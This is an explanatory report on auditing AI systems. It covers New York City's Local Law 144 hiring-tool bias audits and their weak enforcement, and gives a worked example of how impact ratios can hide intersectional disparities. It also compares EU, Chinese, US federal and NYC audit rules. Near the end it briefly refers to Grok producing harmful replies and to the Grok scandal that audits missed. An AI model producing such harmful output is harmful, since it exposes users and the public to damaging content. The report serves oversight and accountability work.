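New York City's AI hiring law requires employers who use an AI hiring tool to have an independent auditor examine it each year for differences between sexes, races and ethnic groups, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

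The law has been in effect since July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer could publish nothing because it has concluded that its recruiters make the real decisions. Outsiders can't tell whether such an employer is exempt, mistaken or ignoring the law.

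In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the publication of results.

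The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but the Comptroller's staff found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department responded that it had no evidence of widespread violations and only limited resources. Because most test calls didn't reach the department, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that violations weren't widespread.

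The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor the yearly audits, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects stricter enforcement now that the department has a new commissioner and more money and staff, but this forecast covers the whole department and is not evidence about hiring tools in particular.

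### A fair ratio that hides an unfair result

The auditors of hiring tools compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. For each group, they calculate

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

A ratio of 1 means the tool selects the group at the same rate as the most frequently selected group. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio.

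Suppose 400 people apply for a job, half of them from ethnic group A and half from group B.

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in group A | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Women in group A | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Men in group B | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Women in group B | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The tool selects 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, so the impact ratio for sex is 1. It also selects 100 of 200 people from each ethnic group, so the ratio for ethnicity is 1 too. But women in group A and men in group B have an impact ratio of 40 / 60, or 0.67. An auditor who looked at sex and ethnicity separately would miss this disparity.

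The city's rules therefore also require ratios for combinations of sex and ethnicity. They don't require ratios for age or disability, so a tool that rejects older applicants could pass without anyone noticing. Smaller groups make the ratios less reliable. With ten people in each row instead of 100, the difference between six and four selected could easily be chance.

Reviewers of messages can make the same mistake. A company that compares dialects and age groups separately could underestimate a gap like the one among older Americans in the customer-service tests.

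### The four sets of rules compared

| | EU | China | US federal agencies | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every year, and before a feature with a likely critical impact | "Regularly"; filing after launch and after changes | Before use, then periodically | Every year |
| Reviewer | The platform, then an auditor it pays | The provider; the authorities can inspect | The agency | An auditor the employer pays |
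| Access | Auditors get relevant data and premises; regulators and approved researchers can request data | Providers must assist the authorities | The agency may have to test without the supplier's code | Depends mainly on the employer and its supplier |
| Publication | Assessments, audits and responses, without confidential parts | Basic details from the filing | Inventory of systems and summaries of waivers | Summary of the audit |
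| Main penalty | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Up to 100,000 yuan under the 2022 rules; suspension of updates | The agency must stop using the system | Up to $1,500 per violation per day |

The EU's rules are the most demanding of the four because they combine a fixed review interval, a trigger for new features, an outside auditor and large fines. But all four sets of rules leave some decisions to the organisation under review. An EU platform decides whether a feature is critical, a Chinese provider decides how often a "regular" review takes place, a US agency decides whether a system is high-impact, and a New York employer decides whether its tool is covered.

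### Better reviews or more paperwork

Fixed duties make organisations look for problems even when nobody has complained. They also leave a record that others can check. Vergnolle could show that X had overlooked Grok only because X had to publish its risk assessments, and the Comptroller could recheck 32 companies only because they had published their audits. The fall in negative audit conclusions in the EU suggests that some companies also correct problems once an auditor has identified them.

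There is also evidence that such duties can produce documents without much protection. X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk, and the yearly audit did not prevent the Grok scandal. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that, under New York City's guidance, employers don't have to act on the results of a bias audit. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 every year, keep using the tool and still meet its audit duty. A rejected applicant might still use the published ratio as evidence, since New York State wrote into its human rights law in December 2025 that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them.

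Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of those it has. The New York evidence supports better enforcement, since reviewers who examined the same published audits more closely found far more possible violations. But enforcement can't fill gaps in what the law requires. The Commission could enforce every deadline in the DSA and still not learn how often Grok writes harmful replies, because neither the yearly assessment nor the audit has to include that figure.

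A regulator could ask for Grok's failure rate without a new law, because the Commission can already demand data from X and an explanation of how X tests its algorithms. An auditor could then estimate the rate from a few thousand of Grok's public replies, drawn at random from the whole year. The auditor should choose the replies itself, so that X can't select favourable ones.
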